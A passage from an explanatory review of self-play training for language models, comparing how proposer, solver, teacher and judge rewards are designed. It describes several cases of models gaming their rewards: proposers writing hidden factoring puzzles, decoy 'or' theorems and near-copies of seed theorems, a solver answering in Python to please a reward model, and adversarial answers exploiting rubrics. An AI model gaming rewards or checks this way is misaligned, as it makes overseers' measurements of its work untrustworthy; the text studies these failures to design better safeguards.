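This rule is strict. In the diagnostic where the student never repaired 47 of the 63 bugs, the teacher repaired only 9 of those 47 at least twice, so the proposer would have received no reward for the other 38. Some of those might still have been worth learning from, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can exclude bugs the student could have learned to repair in another way.

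Over the full training, the student's score rose from 27.7 to 31.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and from 11.0 to 17.2 per cent on a benchmark of command-line tasks that it hadn't trained on. Access to a teacher explains only part of the gain. A version that also learned from the teacher's repairs, but kept the original solve-rate reward for the proposer, reached 29.9 and 14.7 per cent. The remaining difference could come from the new reward or from the stricter choice of training tasks, because Liang and colleagues changed both together.

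The teacher doesn't have to be better overall. A 9-billion-parameter teacher solved fewer benchmark issues than the untrained student, 192 against 195 of the 688 that all the models completed, but the student still solved 208 after training with it. The comparison does have to use the current student, however. When Liang and colleagues used the gap between two frozen models instead, 42 per cent of the bugs chosen for reinforcement learning in the first round did not meet the rule for the current student, and the score fell from 30.2 to 28.2.

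Four attempts are also few enough for luck to matter. Suppose a bug's tests pass half the time, whichever model attempts the repair. With four attempts by each model, the bug would meet one of the two conditions about 35 per cent of the time, even though there is nothing to learn from it. The proposer still has some incentive to write such bugs, though much less than a solve-rate reward would give it.

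### Asking for the factors of a huge number

Suppose a proposer multiplies two 300-digit primes and sets the task of factoring the product. The task has one correct answer, which a verifier can check with a single multiplication. The proposer has the answer because it chose the primes. No published method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time, so the solver fails every attempt and learns nothing. Training the solver to imitate the proposer's answer wouldn't help either, because these two primes don't help it factor the next number.

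Language models already write puzzles like this. In *The Token Games* (2026), a benchmark in which models set puzzles for each other, GPT-5.4 wrote six lines of code that hid a factoring problem. One of the factors was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a well-known prime, and the opposing model didn't find it. No training was involved, so the puzzle isn't evidence that a reward produced the trick. But it shows that a proposer wouldn't have to find this trick by chance, as it would have to with a test seeded with a hash of the submitted code.

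Applying each scheme's rule to the 300-digit version gives these results.

| Scheme | Who has to solve the task | Reward for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, with undoing | Alice, in the easy direction | Close to the maximum |
| Plappert and colleagues | Alice, in the easy direction | The maximum |
| *SAGE* | The setter, which knows the factors | The maximum |
| Dennis and colleagues | A second student | 0 |
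| Zhang and colleagues, with a split teacher | A demonstrator without the factors | 0, apart from the realism bonus |
| Liang and colleagues | A frozen teacher | 0 |

Making the proposer solve its own task does not stop this trick. Subtracting Alice's time even helps it, because multiplying is quick. The schemes that defeat it give the task to a model that sees only what the solver sees. Without that separation, replaying moves, as Zhang and colleagues do, would not be enough, because a teacher that remembered the factors could reuse them when it faced the problem again. *SAGE* could prevent the trick by having a fresh copy of the setter answer from the problem's text alone.

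A difficulty reward that is zero when the solver always fails, such as Zhao and colleagues', also blocks the 300-digit version. Pu and colleagues' reward has no such exception and would give that version the maximum reward.

But the proposer can choose smaller primes. According to *Searching for Primes* (2026), only 3,030 primes have exactly 16 binary digits, and they give about 4.6 million products, few enough to list in a table. Each extra digit roughly doubles the number of primes, and the table becomes impractical at around 32 digits. Somewhere between 16 and 32 digits, a solver without a calculator would probably succeed about one time in four, and the proposer would earn nearly the full difficulty reward. The proposer could then add a digit whenever the solver improved, which is the tunnel vision that Wei and colleagues warn about. A frozen teacher limits this, because the proposer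 stops earning rewards once the student factors as well as the teacher.

Tasks that are easier to write than to solve shouldn't all be banned, because a solver can learn from them. Zhao and colleagues' solver, for example, learns by looking for an input that makes a program give a certain output. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play depends on this gap between writing and solving, and that a larger gap can offer more to learn until it exceeds the solver's capacity. Beyond that point, the tasks look like noise and learning stalls. Trying a task on a second solver that lacks the proposer's secret is a rough way to check whether it is too hard.

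A teacher's success doesn't show that the task is worth learning. In the earlier question about a shop's two price cuts, with £56 as the reference answer, a frozen teacher that always takes both cuts from the original price would succeed four times out of four, and a student that never does would fail every time. Under Liang and colleagues' rule, the proposer would receive its full reward, and the student would train to copy the teacher's reading of an ambiguous sentence.

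## Adding a judge of task quality

A task can be pointless even if it has a correct answer, a useful solve rate and a teacher that solves it every time. A person reading the task would usually notice this, so several groups use a language model as a judge. The judge scores the quality of each proposed task, and its score becomes part of the proposer's reward.

Bailey and colleagues tested the idea over an unusually long run. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that specialises in Lean proofs. One copy is the solver, one is the proposer, and the third is a judge that they call the guide. The solver and proposer learn during the run, but the guide stays fixed. A round goes like this:

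1. The proposer reads each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
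5. The proposer earns the difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score.

The difficulty reward is 1 minus the solve rate, but it drops to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the round. The guide marks each theorem for its relevance to the target (0 to 5), the complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and whether it includes premises that the proof doesn't need (0 or 1). The marks combine as

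guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0. A complexity mark of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0.

| Proposed theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directly useful lemma with one plain conclusion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A related lemma with a two-part conclusion and an unnecessary premise | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A neat theorem that has nothing to do with the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
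| A relevant theorem that ends in several unrelated "or" clauses | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two parts are multiplied, so a contrived theorem with a guide score of 0 gets no reward, however hard it is. The rubric penalizes irrelevance much less. If the solver proves the unrelated theorem in one attempt out of eight, the proposer gets 4 × 0.875 = 3.5. It gets the same reward for the directly useful lemma if the solver proves it half the time. A proposer could therefore do fairly well by writing neat theorems on the wrong subject, although its prompt steers it towards the target.

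### Why theorems ending in "or" score well

Without the guide's score in its reward, the proposer drifted into writing the long "or" statements described earlier. This began after about 4 million generated attempts, so a shorter run might not have shown it.

An "or" statement is true if any one of its clauses is true. An example is "if n is a positive odd number, then n² + 1 is divisible by 5, or n + 3 is prime, or n² − 1 is divisible by 8." Only the last clause always holds, and Lean accepts a proof of that clause as a proof of the whole statement. On its own, the last clause might be so easy that the proposer would get no reward for it. Adding the other two clauses makes the solver fail more often, because it has to work out which clause to prove, but the theorem is just as valid.

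Adding clauses also protects the proposer from its own mistakes, because an extra "or" clause can never make a true statement false. Suppose the solver can prove 30 per cent of the claims the proposer writes. A theorem that joins five independent claims with "or" is then provable 83 per cent of the time. If only one of the five is provable and the solver picks a clause at random, the solve rate is 0.2 and the difficulty reward is 0.8. This would explain why the unguided proposer wrote far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, and why the solver, which was practising how to spot decoy clauses, still proved no more of the targets.

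Ordinary theorems also use "or", for instance to state that the solutions of an equation are x = 2 or x = 3. The guide's rubric therefore allows a few closely related alternatives and gives a score of 0 only when the clauses are numerous or unrelated.

### How much the guide added

Bailey and colleagues compared four versions of the loop with plain reinforcement learning, in which the solver practises only on the targets.

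| Version | Proposer sees targets | Proposer learns | Guide's score in reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Projected ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Projected ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no guide, better than plain reinforcement learning |
| No targets in the prompt | No | Yes | No | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

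They estimated each ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved so far against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and taking the level the curve approaches. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. When they refitted the full method's curve 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, its ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the unguided ceiling is equally uncertain, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the run also lowered the full method's ceiling by 1.6 points. None of these checks measures how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

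The full method had solved more targets than the unguided one at every point in training, which is better evidence than the projections. But it was already ahead before the unguided proposer drifted, so preventing "or" theorems can't account for the whole lead. The full method may also have had a guide that favoured better theorems from the start, or its run may have been luckier.

Showing the proposer the targets made a clearer difference than adding the guide. The second and fourth versions in the table both lack the guide and differ only in the prompt, and removing the targets from it eliminated the entire benefit of self-play. The proposer still wrote many hard, provable theorems, but they did not help with solving the targets. The full method's ceiling was 7 per cent higher than that of plain reinforcement learning, and the version with the targets but no guide kept most of that gain.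 For a builder who can use only one of the two measures, showing the proposer the targets is the better choice.

Bailey and colleagues also found that the full method solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved. The comparison favours the full method, because it covers only targets the other method failed on and because the full method had 8 million attempts against 4 million. The solver trained on more of a target's helper theorems as it got closer to proving that target, as would be expected if those theorems helped. But a solver that was getting better at everything would show the same pattern.

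Once the solver had mastered the frozen proposer's theorems, that version turned back into plain reinforcement learning.

The way the solver learns can also leave the proposer without reward. In another run, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-relative method similar to those used in many of these loops. The solver's entropy collapsed, meaning its attempts at a theorem became nearly identical. Eight identical attempts either all succeed or all fail, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from, and the final ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO alone. A guide cannot fix this, because its quality score multiplies a reward that is already zero. Training only on correct proofs of harder theorems, as in the main run, kept the attempts varied.

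These results are consistent with the finding by Pu and colleagues that a strict validity gate is enough to keep self-play stable. Pu and colleagues measured whether the solver's accuracy collapsed on tasks like those it trained on, while Bailey and colleagues measured how many outside theorems their solver could prove. Lean is a very strict gate, and the unguided solver didn't collapse. It learned from correct proofs throughout and ended up well ahead of plain reinforcement learning. A gate can ensure that the solver trains on correct proofs, but those proofs may be unlike the ones needed for the target theorems.

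### Who checks the judge?

The guide's rubric was written partly in response to earlier failures. Before the main experiment, Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the resulting theorems, and added instructions for the guide to mark such theorems down. The rule about unrelated "or" clauses seems to be one of these additions. The low share of "or" theorems in the main run therefore shows mainly that the guide could enforce a rule against a known fault. If the proposer starts producing theorems with a new fault, somebody has to notice it and write another rule.

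The guide's average score started high and stayed high, while the difficulty reward rose. A builder would hope for this, but a proposer that had learned to write whatever the guide scores highly could produce the same figures. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to give higher scores to theorems that were soon followed by a proof of their target.

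In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) needed a judge because their tasks were open-ended instructions with no answers to check. One 3-billion-parameter model acted as both the proposer, which wrote the instructions, and the solver, which responded to them. A separate reward model graded the responses, and the proposer received a higher reward when the grades were lower. In some of the experiments, the play eventually turned into what they call "adversarial nonsense". The reward hacking they describe, however, was by the solver, which began answering most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped, because one reward model gave those answers high grades.

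To improve quality, the original, untrained model marked each exchange out of 7, and this mark was added to both roles' rewards. Only two of the seven points concern the instruction, which must contain an identifiable task and be clear and well structured. The other five depend on the response. The proposer therefore gets most of its quality reward when the solver answers well, which works against its reward for low grades. No point depends on whether the instruction can be carried out. One sample instruction from training asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank, and the solver replied that this was "highly challenging, if not impossible".

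The quality mark made almost no difference when training began from the original model. On an instruction-following benchmark, the trained model's responses beat the original's 40.6 per cent of the time with the mark and 40.1 per cent without it. The mark mattered more when Kuba and colleagues started from a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The win rate was then 43.1 per cent with the mark and 40.0 per cent without it. They had also switched to a more reliable reward model for these runs, so the comparison doesn't show that the mark would have stopped the Python habit.

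*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one 3-billion-parameter model as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores both questions and answers. The proposer's reward is the average of three numbers: the question's quality score, 1 minus the average score of the solver's answers, and a score for correct formatting. Questions with a quality score below 0.7 don't enter the pool.

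Averaging protects the loop less than multiplying by a score that can fall to zero. Suppose the judge gives an unsolvable question a quality score of 0.1 and the solver's answers to it also average 0.1. If the format is correct, the proposer gets a reward of (0.1 + 0.9 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. It gets the same reward for a sound question with a quality score of 0.9 whose answers average 0.9. The filter keeps the unsolvable question away from the solver, but the proposer is still rewarded for it and learns to write more like it. A simple fix would be to give no reward for questions the filter rejects.

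Removing the filter lowered the average benchmark score from 59.9 to 56.2 per cent. Almost all of the drop was on benchmarks unlike the questions that had seeded the loop, where the average fell from 44.0 to 33.1 per cent. On the others it fell by about one point. The filter also removes malformed output, such as a question that still contains its blank template, so the result doesn't show how often the proposer wrote unsolvable questions to raise its reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues give that behaviour as a reason for having the judge but don't measure it.

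Their judge is rewarded only for writing its score in the right format, not for scoring accurately. It also shares its weights with the proposer and solver, so training those roles can change how it scores. The question pool grew steadily over more than 250 steps, which they take as a sign that quality stayed high. But the judge decides what enters the pool, so the pool would also have grown if the judge had become too lenient.

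### Training the judge, or attacking it

*J-Zero* trains its judge, a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the loop produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer is labeled better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks is labeled better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so training doesn't simply reinforce its existing preferences.

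The labels were not always right. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it agreed with the label on 87.9 per cent of the first kind of pair at the start, falling to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder. It agreed on only 21.1 per cent of the second kind in the first iteration, because the solver could not yet handle the subtasks reliably and assembling their answers usually made the result worse. Agreement on these pairs passed 50 per cent in the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. A builder could leave out the second kind of pair until an outside check shows that its labels have become reliable.

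Training the judge still improved the solver's results. With a fixed judge, the solver kept up with the full loop for three iterations and then levelled off, while the full loop kept improving through all ten. The solver with the fixed judge finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. But this judge grades only answers, not tasks, so an impossible task on which every answer is poor earns the proposer close to the full difficulty reward. A later filter keeps only the tasks whose answers vary most in score. It should remove that impossible task, but it is applied too late to affect the proposer's reward. It could also keep a vague task that the judge marks inconsistently. The gain from training the judge is therefore good evidence about grading open-ended answers, but weak evidence about keeping bad tasks out.

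A builder can also look for a rubric's loopholes before training on it. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical writing tasks, where the proposer writes both the task and a rubric for marking the answers. Another language model, the adversary, reads the rubric and tries to write an answer that scores as highly as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the loop revises the task and rubric, keeping a new criterion only if it favours the honest answer.

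Nearly 99 per cent of the rubrics failed this test. The test is strict, since a rubric fails even if the honest answer scores 0.15 higher than the useless one, but in the experiments with a 9-billion-parameter solver, the useless answer scored 0.43 higher on average. One rubric, for a question about an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, missed two clinical errors: understating the patient's stroke risk and recommending a reduced drug dose without justification. After the repair, the average reward for the solver's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

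Repairs cut the useless answer's average lead to 0.01, but after the first repair the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The loop allows two repairs and then admits the task, even if the adversary still wins. Dai and colleagues argue that a partly repaired rubric is better than the original and that keeping it preserves variety. On a benchmark of tasks written by physicians, the solver scored 0.424 with the original rubrics and 0.533 with the full method. Most of that gain came from improving the tasks and rubrics during training, which raised the score to 0.506 without the adversary.

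They also sorted 12,147 cases in which the solver's highest-scoring answer to a task was not its best. In a third of them, the answer contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Another 29 per cent came from loosely worded criteria, such as those that gave credit for merely mentioning a topic. The rubrics mostly needed to penalise errors and use more exact wording. Requiring more content would have fixed hardly any cases.

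This loop keeps the proposer's weights fixed, so it doesn't test what a proposer would do to a judge during training. But the method would transfer easily. A builder could ask a model for the least useful theorem that still gets a high score from Bailey and colleagues' guide, and would probably soon find the neat, unrelated theorem that scores 4 out of 8. Finding that loophole before a long run takes less work than reading thousands of theorems afterwards.

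### Starting from real problems

Some loops have no judge of task quality and rely on real problems to guide the proposer. The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), introduced by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma in 2025, is an early example for Lean. Its proposer starts from theorems that the solver has already proved. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the proposer as training to write theorems that the current solver can barely prove. *Bourbaki* (2025) explains that the solver then practises on both the new theorems and the original ones.

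According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's theorems tended to cluster around particular topics even when the real theorems it started from were diverse. Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own 3,323 targets, and their method overtook it after about a million attempts. The two methods train the solver differently and start from different theorems, so the improvement can't all be credited to the guide. *CompassPlay* has since compared its own reward with the guided reward, using solved theorems as the starting points for the guided version.

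*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) starts from 146 programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved in 100 attempts, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer reads one of these and writes an easier version, which the loop accepts if the solver gets it right 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of its own problem without seeing the original again, so that it can't just copy the original's features. The loop rejects any problem that is too similar to an earlier one.

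On 216 later problems, the trained model solved 33.7 per cent within 20 attempts, against 31.2 per cent for the released version of *Absolute Zero*, which doesn't use real problems as guides. Jana and colleagues used those same 216 problems to pick the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates their score a little. Across three runs, the model also solved 11 of the 146 original problems at some point, but no single run solved more than 6, and the model often later failed problems it had already solved.

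A quality judge might have caught flaws in the sample problems from Jana and colleagues. One original problem is about a man in iron armour who can't move when he is next to a magnet. The proposer sensibly simplified this into finding the largest open area in a grid. Its harder version then says that the grid "may have diagonal connections", which leaves the rule unclear, and "additional complex patterns of walls", which adds no new idea. Jana and colleagues report that the model often borrows superficial details from the original and makes problems harder by piling on constraints. They suggest adding a judge, since models can often recognise a good stepping stone more reliably than write one.

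*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, a method built on R-Zero that uses real problems as examples rather than as targets. These come from a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600 human-labelled questions, 1 or 5 per cent of a public collection. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt contains between zero and five of them. The solver also trains on the pool. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark score was 53.7 per cent for R-Zero, 55.1 with the smaller pool and 56.7 with the larger one. Some of this improvement may come from training the solver on labelled questions rather than from better proposals.

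The questions differed more than the scores. R-Zero's questions became much more repetitive during the first 50 steps, according to a measure that counts distinct pairs of neighbouring words. The measure then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long and so contained more word pairs. Yu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. R-Few's questions became harder while their length and variety stayed steady.

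Yu and colleagues also describe a reward for similarity to the human questions, but it doesn't appear in their reward formula or algorithm, which otherwise match R-Zero's. If the formula is complete, examples in the prompt, some preliminary training and a better-trained solver were enough to prevent the drift without any change to the proposer's reward. Examples would then be a simple first defence, though perhaps not a lasting one, since R-Few trained its proposer for only 50 steps. Bailey and colleagues' unguided proposer also had a real theorem in every prompt but still ended up writing long strings of "or" clauses, though only after millions of attempts.

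## Paying the proposer for what the solver learns

A quality judge only predicts whether a task will be useful. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) present SOAR, a loop that trains copies of the solver on the proposed tasks and rewards the proposer for how much the copies improve at real problems.

They chose target problems that the solver could hardly learn from directly. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, 128 attempts at each problem in three collections of competition mathematics, and kept only the problems it failed every time. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, and they set aside half of each for testing. The proposer and solver both start as copies of the same model. A round goes like this:

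1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 problems, with an answer to each. Its prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry but contains none of the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for 10 steps.
3. Each copy makes one attempt at each of 64 hard problems, which the loop draws afresh every round from the training half.
4. The proposer earns the average improvement of the four copies, and every problem in the set gets the same reward.
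5. The loop discards the copies and returns to the old solver. If the average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01, it instead promotes one of the trained copies to be the new solver.

If θ stands for the solver's weights, θ′ for a copy's weights after training on a set X, and Q for the 64 hard problems, the reward from one copy is

R(X) = accuracy(θ′, Q) − accuracy(θ, Q).

A set of questions like the one about a shop's two price cuts could score well on solve rate, but here it would get no reward unless practising on it helped the solver with competition problems.

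### SOAR against a difficulty reward

Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh solvers on the hard training problems plus questions from various sources. They then measured the share of unseen hard problems each solver solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Questions added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| 128 from a proposer trained on a difficulty reward | 14.1% | 9.6% |
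| 128 from SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| The 128 to 256 that led to SOAR's promotions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| The full MATH training set, written by people | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The untrained model solved 7.5 per cent of the MATH problems within 32 attempts, although it had earlier failed each of them 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the earlier failures partly to bad luck. A problem that the model solves once in 400 attempts on average has a 73 per cent chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and about an 8 per cent chance of being solved within 32 new ones. The gains are also small in absolute terms. With a single attempt per problem, the solver trained on SOAR's promotion questions solved only 1.7 per cent of the MATH problems, up from 0.5 per cent with hard problems alone.

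The difficulty reward was 1 minus the solve rate, averaged over each set of 64. Two of the three proposers trained on it wrote useful questions, but solvers given the third one's questions made little or no progress on any of the three collections. That proposer probably accounts for much of the 5-point gap on MATH. Averaging the reward over a set gave these proposers a less precise signal than the usual score for each task. They still learned to raise their reward, which climbed smoothly while their questions became more alike. This is a good sign of gaming. SOAR's proposers, by contrast, kept nearly all of their original variety.

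Training the proposer mostly made its questions more reliable. Some solvers did about as well with questions from an untrained proposer, but results with those questions varied more. On OlympiadBench, which SOAR never used for its rewards, questions from the trained and untrained proposers gave similar results.

### How much luck the reward contains

One extra right answer out of 64 raises measured accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the 1-point threshold for promotion. If training has given a copy a true accuracy of 2 per cent on the hard problems, it will get none of the 64 right about 27 per cent of the time, and three or more right about 14 per cent of the time. The measured gain for the same copy could therefore be anything from zero to nearly 5 points on a single test.

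Rewards have to be averaged to limit the effect of lucky answers. Each set's reward is averaged over four copies, so one lucky answer adds only 0.4 points. The promotion decision uses all four sets over three rounds, which makes 48 training runs and 3,072 graded answers. To pass the threshold, those runs must produce at least 31 more right answers than the old solver would have.

The 48 runs aren't independent, because all 16 runs in a round use the same 64 problems. If those problems happen to be easy, every set scores higher. This does little harm to the proposer's update, which compares each set with the other three. It could trigger a promotion if the next two rounds used the same problems, but they use new ones. The loop also promotes a copy from the highest-scoring set, which favours a set that scored well by luck. Sundaram and colleagues limit this by choosing the copy with the median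 score within that set.

This kind of noise slows the proposer's learning but doesn't steer it towards any particular fault. A set that only makes the solver's results more erratic earns nothing on average. Dennis and colleagues' reward can favour such a set because it uses the antagonist's best run.

One weakness of a shared reward is that a worthless problem receives as much as the 63 others in its set. One of SOAR's promotion questions asked for x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² and gave the answer as 3, although the equation has two unknowns. The proposer should learn to avoid such questions if they keep appearing in sets that do badly, but this could take a long time because the rewards are so few and noisy.

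### Useful questions with wrong answers

SOAR does not check the proposer's answers. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade samples of the questions afterwards. They also estimated how many distinct questions a set of 128 effectively contained.

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Effective number of distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 54% | 23% | 35 |
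| Difficulty reward | 64% | 56% | 11 |
| SOAR's trained proposer | 70% | 37% | 32 to 35 |
| SOAR's promotion questions | 65% | 33% | 28 |

Two-thirds of the promotion questions had no correct answer, yet as a set they helped the solver more than other questions, over half of which had correct answers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver stuck on hard problems, a question's structure and coherence matter more than whether its answer is correct.

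The figures support only part of this. The promotion questions were hardly more likely to be well posed than those from the difficulty reward, so well-posedness can't explain why they worked better. Variety is a more likely reason. To test whether wrong answers are harmless, a builder could correct them and train another solver on the same questions. The result may also depend on how weak the solver is. Wrong labels can do little harm to a model that solves almost none of its target problems, but they could do more to R-Zero's solver, which was already fairly capable.

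### Estimating the gain without training a copy

SOAR's other drawback is the amount of computing it needs. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) notes that giving one reward to a whole dataset could in principle take thousands of times as much computing as rewarding each example. The paper instead estimates each example's influence on the final result. *CompassPlay* uses gradients to make a simpler estimate of this kind.

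A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives how quickly a loss rises as that weight increases. The loss here measures how unlikely the solver finds the text of a correct solution. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Take some reference problems with known solutions, and compute the gradient of the solver's average loss on them, g_ref.
2. Take a proposed task with a verified solution, and compute its gradient, g. A small training step on this task would change the solver's weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size.
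3. For a small change in the weights, the change in the reference loss is approximately g_ref multiplied by the change in the weights, weight by weight, and added up. This sum is −η⟨g, g_ref⟩. The reference loss therefore falls by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, with an error that shrinks with η².
4. Divide by the lengths of the two gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖).

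The reward is 1 if training on the task would move the solver in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and negative if the task would make the solver worse at them. Only tasks that the solver sometimes solves qualify.

The division in the last step prevents a proposer from increasing its reward just by making the gradient longer. Suppose the model has two weights and g_ref is (1, 0). A task with gradient (1, 0) points in the right direction, and its product with g_ref is 1. A task with gradient (3, 4) mostly changes the wrong weight, but its product is 3. After the division, the first task scores 1 and the second 0.6. With one run for each reward, the cosine reward averaged 58.3 per cent on coding and 48.1 per cent on mathematics late in training, while the undivided product averaged 56.0 and 45.2.

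The cosine only approximates how much the solver learns. It predicts the effect of one small training step on a correct written solution, whereas the solver learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement-learning gradients would match the training more closely, but in single runs they gave lower accuracy and took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93.

### What the gradient reward added

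For the coding experiments, the reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions. The proposer never saw this set and still wrote programming tasks. Over three runs each, training with the cosine reward gave average scores of 58.4 per cent on coding and 50.4 per cent on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 per cent for *Absolute Zero*'s reward.

The gain on coding is smaller than the gain on mathematics but more certain, at about three and a half times its standard error compared with about one and a half times for mathematics. The mathematics results are also uneven. On a benchmark drawn from the same collection as the reference problems, the model trained with the cosine reward scored 63.3 per cent, while the single run that trained only the solver role scored 66.1. Computing the gradients made each step about 37 per cent slower. After 69 GPU-hours of training with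 each reward, the cosine reward was ahead by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with SOAR, which did much worse. It finished at 42.2 per cent on coding and 33.2 on mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.6 and 40.5. But SOAR had no public code, so this was a reimplementation, and it differed from the original in five ways:

- The copies trained with a different reinforcement-learning method.
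- Each training step used only one type of problem.
- The accuracy gain replaced the proposer's whole reward, rather than only its difficulty term.
- The proposer did not learn in rounds that promoted a solver.
- A promotion carried over the copy's weights but not the state of its optimizer.

It also ran only once, for 20 rounds, while Sundaram and colleagues allowed up to 200. The comparison shows that SOAR's reward takes a lot of compute, but it gives little evidence of how well the method can perform.

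*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward to train a proposer that writes questions and answers from textbook passages. It scores each question against 800 science questions that the proposer doesn't see, adjusting the question's gradient for the way the optimizer changes the weights. An 8-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning rose from 34.4 to 40.6 per cent, while R-Zero reached 37.1. R-Zero had no labelled science questions, so some of INFUSER's advantage may come from the extra data.

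Chen, Lu and colleagues also found that the usual group-relative method can amplify noise. It divides each reward by the spread within its group, so when eight questions from one passage have almost identical scores, tiny random differences become strong training signals. To reduce this effect, they add the average spread across all the groups in the batch to the divisor. If a group's spread is 0.01 and the average is 0.04, its signal becomes one-fifth as strong.

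For software repair tasks, *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cosine by 1 if the task passes a validity check and by 0 if it fails. Its 9-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 50.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 47.0 for the paper's version of Wei and colleagues' method. The paper doesn't test the gradient reward separately. The score was 46.2 without the skills collected from the solver's past attempts, so much of the gain probably comes from those skills.

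Both designs have a loophole, because an invalid task earns 0 while a valid task with a negative cosine earns less. A proposer that can find nothing useful to write about a passage or a software project therefore earns more by writing something malformed. Chen, Lu and colleagues argue that useful questions still earn more than invalid ones, which is true but only helps if the proposer can write them. *Optimsyn* (2026), a method for generating synthetic data, subtracts a fixed penalty for invalid output. With a cosine reward, a penalty of 1 would close the loophole, because no valid task can score below −1.

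### How the Lean proposer came to copy

On Bailey and colleagues' Lean theorems, the cosine reward led to the copying described earlier, which reached 96 per cent by iteration 75. The reference was the proof of the seed, the solved theorem shown to the proposer. If the new theorem is the seed with different names, the two proofs are almost the same, so the cosine is close to 1.

The proposer soon learned this. An audit at iteration 39 standardised all theorem and variable names and found that 77.5 per cent of the eligible theorems were then exact copies.

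The gradient estimate was sound. Training on a copy would make the solver better at predicting the seed's proof, but the solver could already prove the seed. The mistake was to measure learning by something the solver had already learned, and then to show it to the proposer.

*CompassPlay* fixes this by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct tokens that the new theorem and the seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 earns 0.095, less than the 0.15 earned by a theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and a J of 0.5. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150.

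| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Average extra targets solved, compared with the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71% | 3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | 13.6 |

Novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, so the cosine seems to contribute something. But each row is one run, and the differences are tiny compared with the 3,323 targets. Even the proposer that mostly copied did slightly better than the one trained on the difficulty reward, perhaps because the solver also practised on the unsolved targets. There is no sign that the copying hurt the solver.

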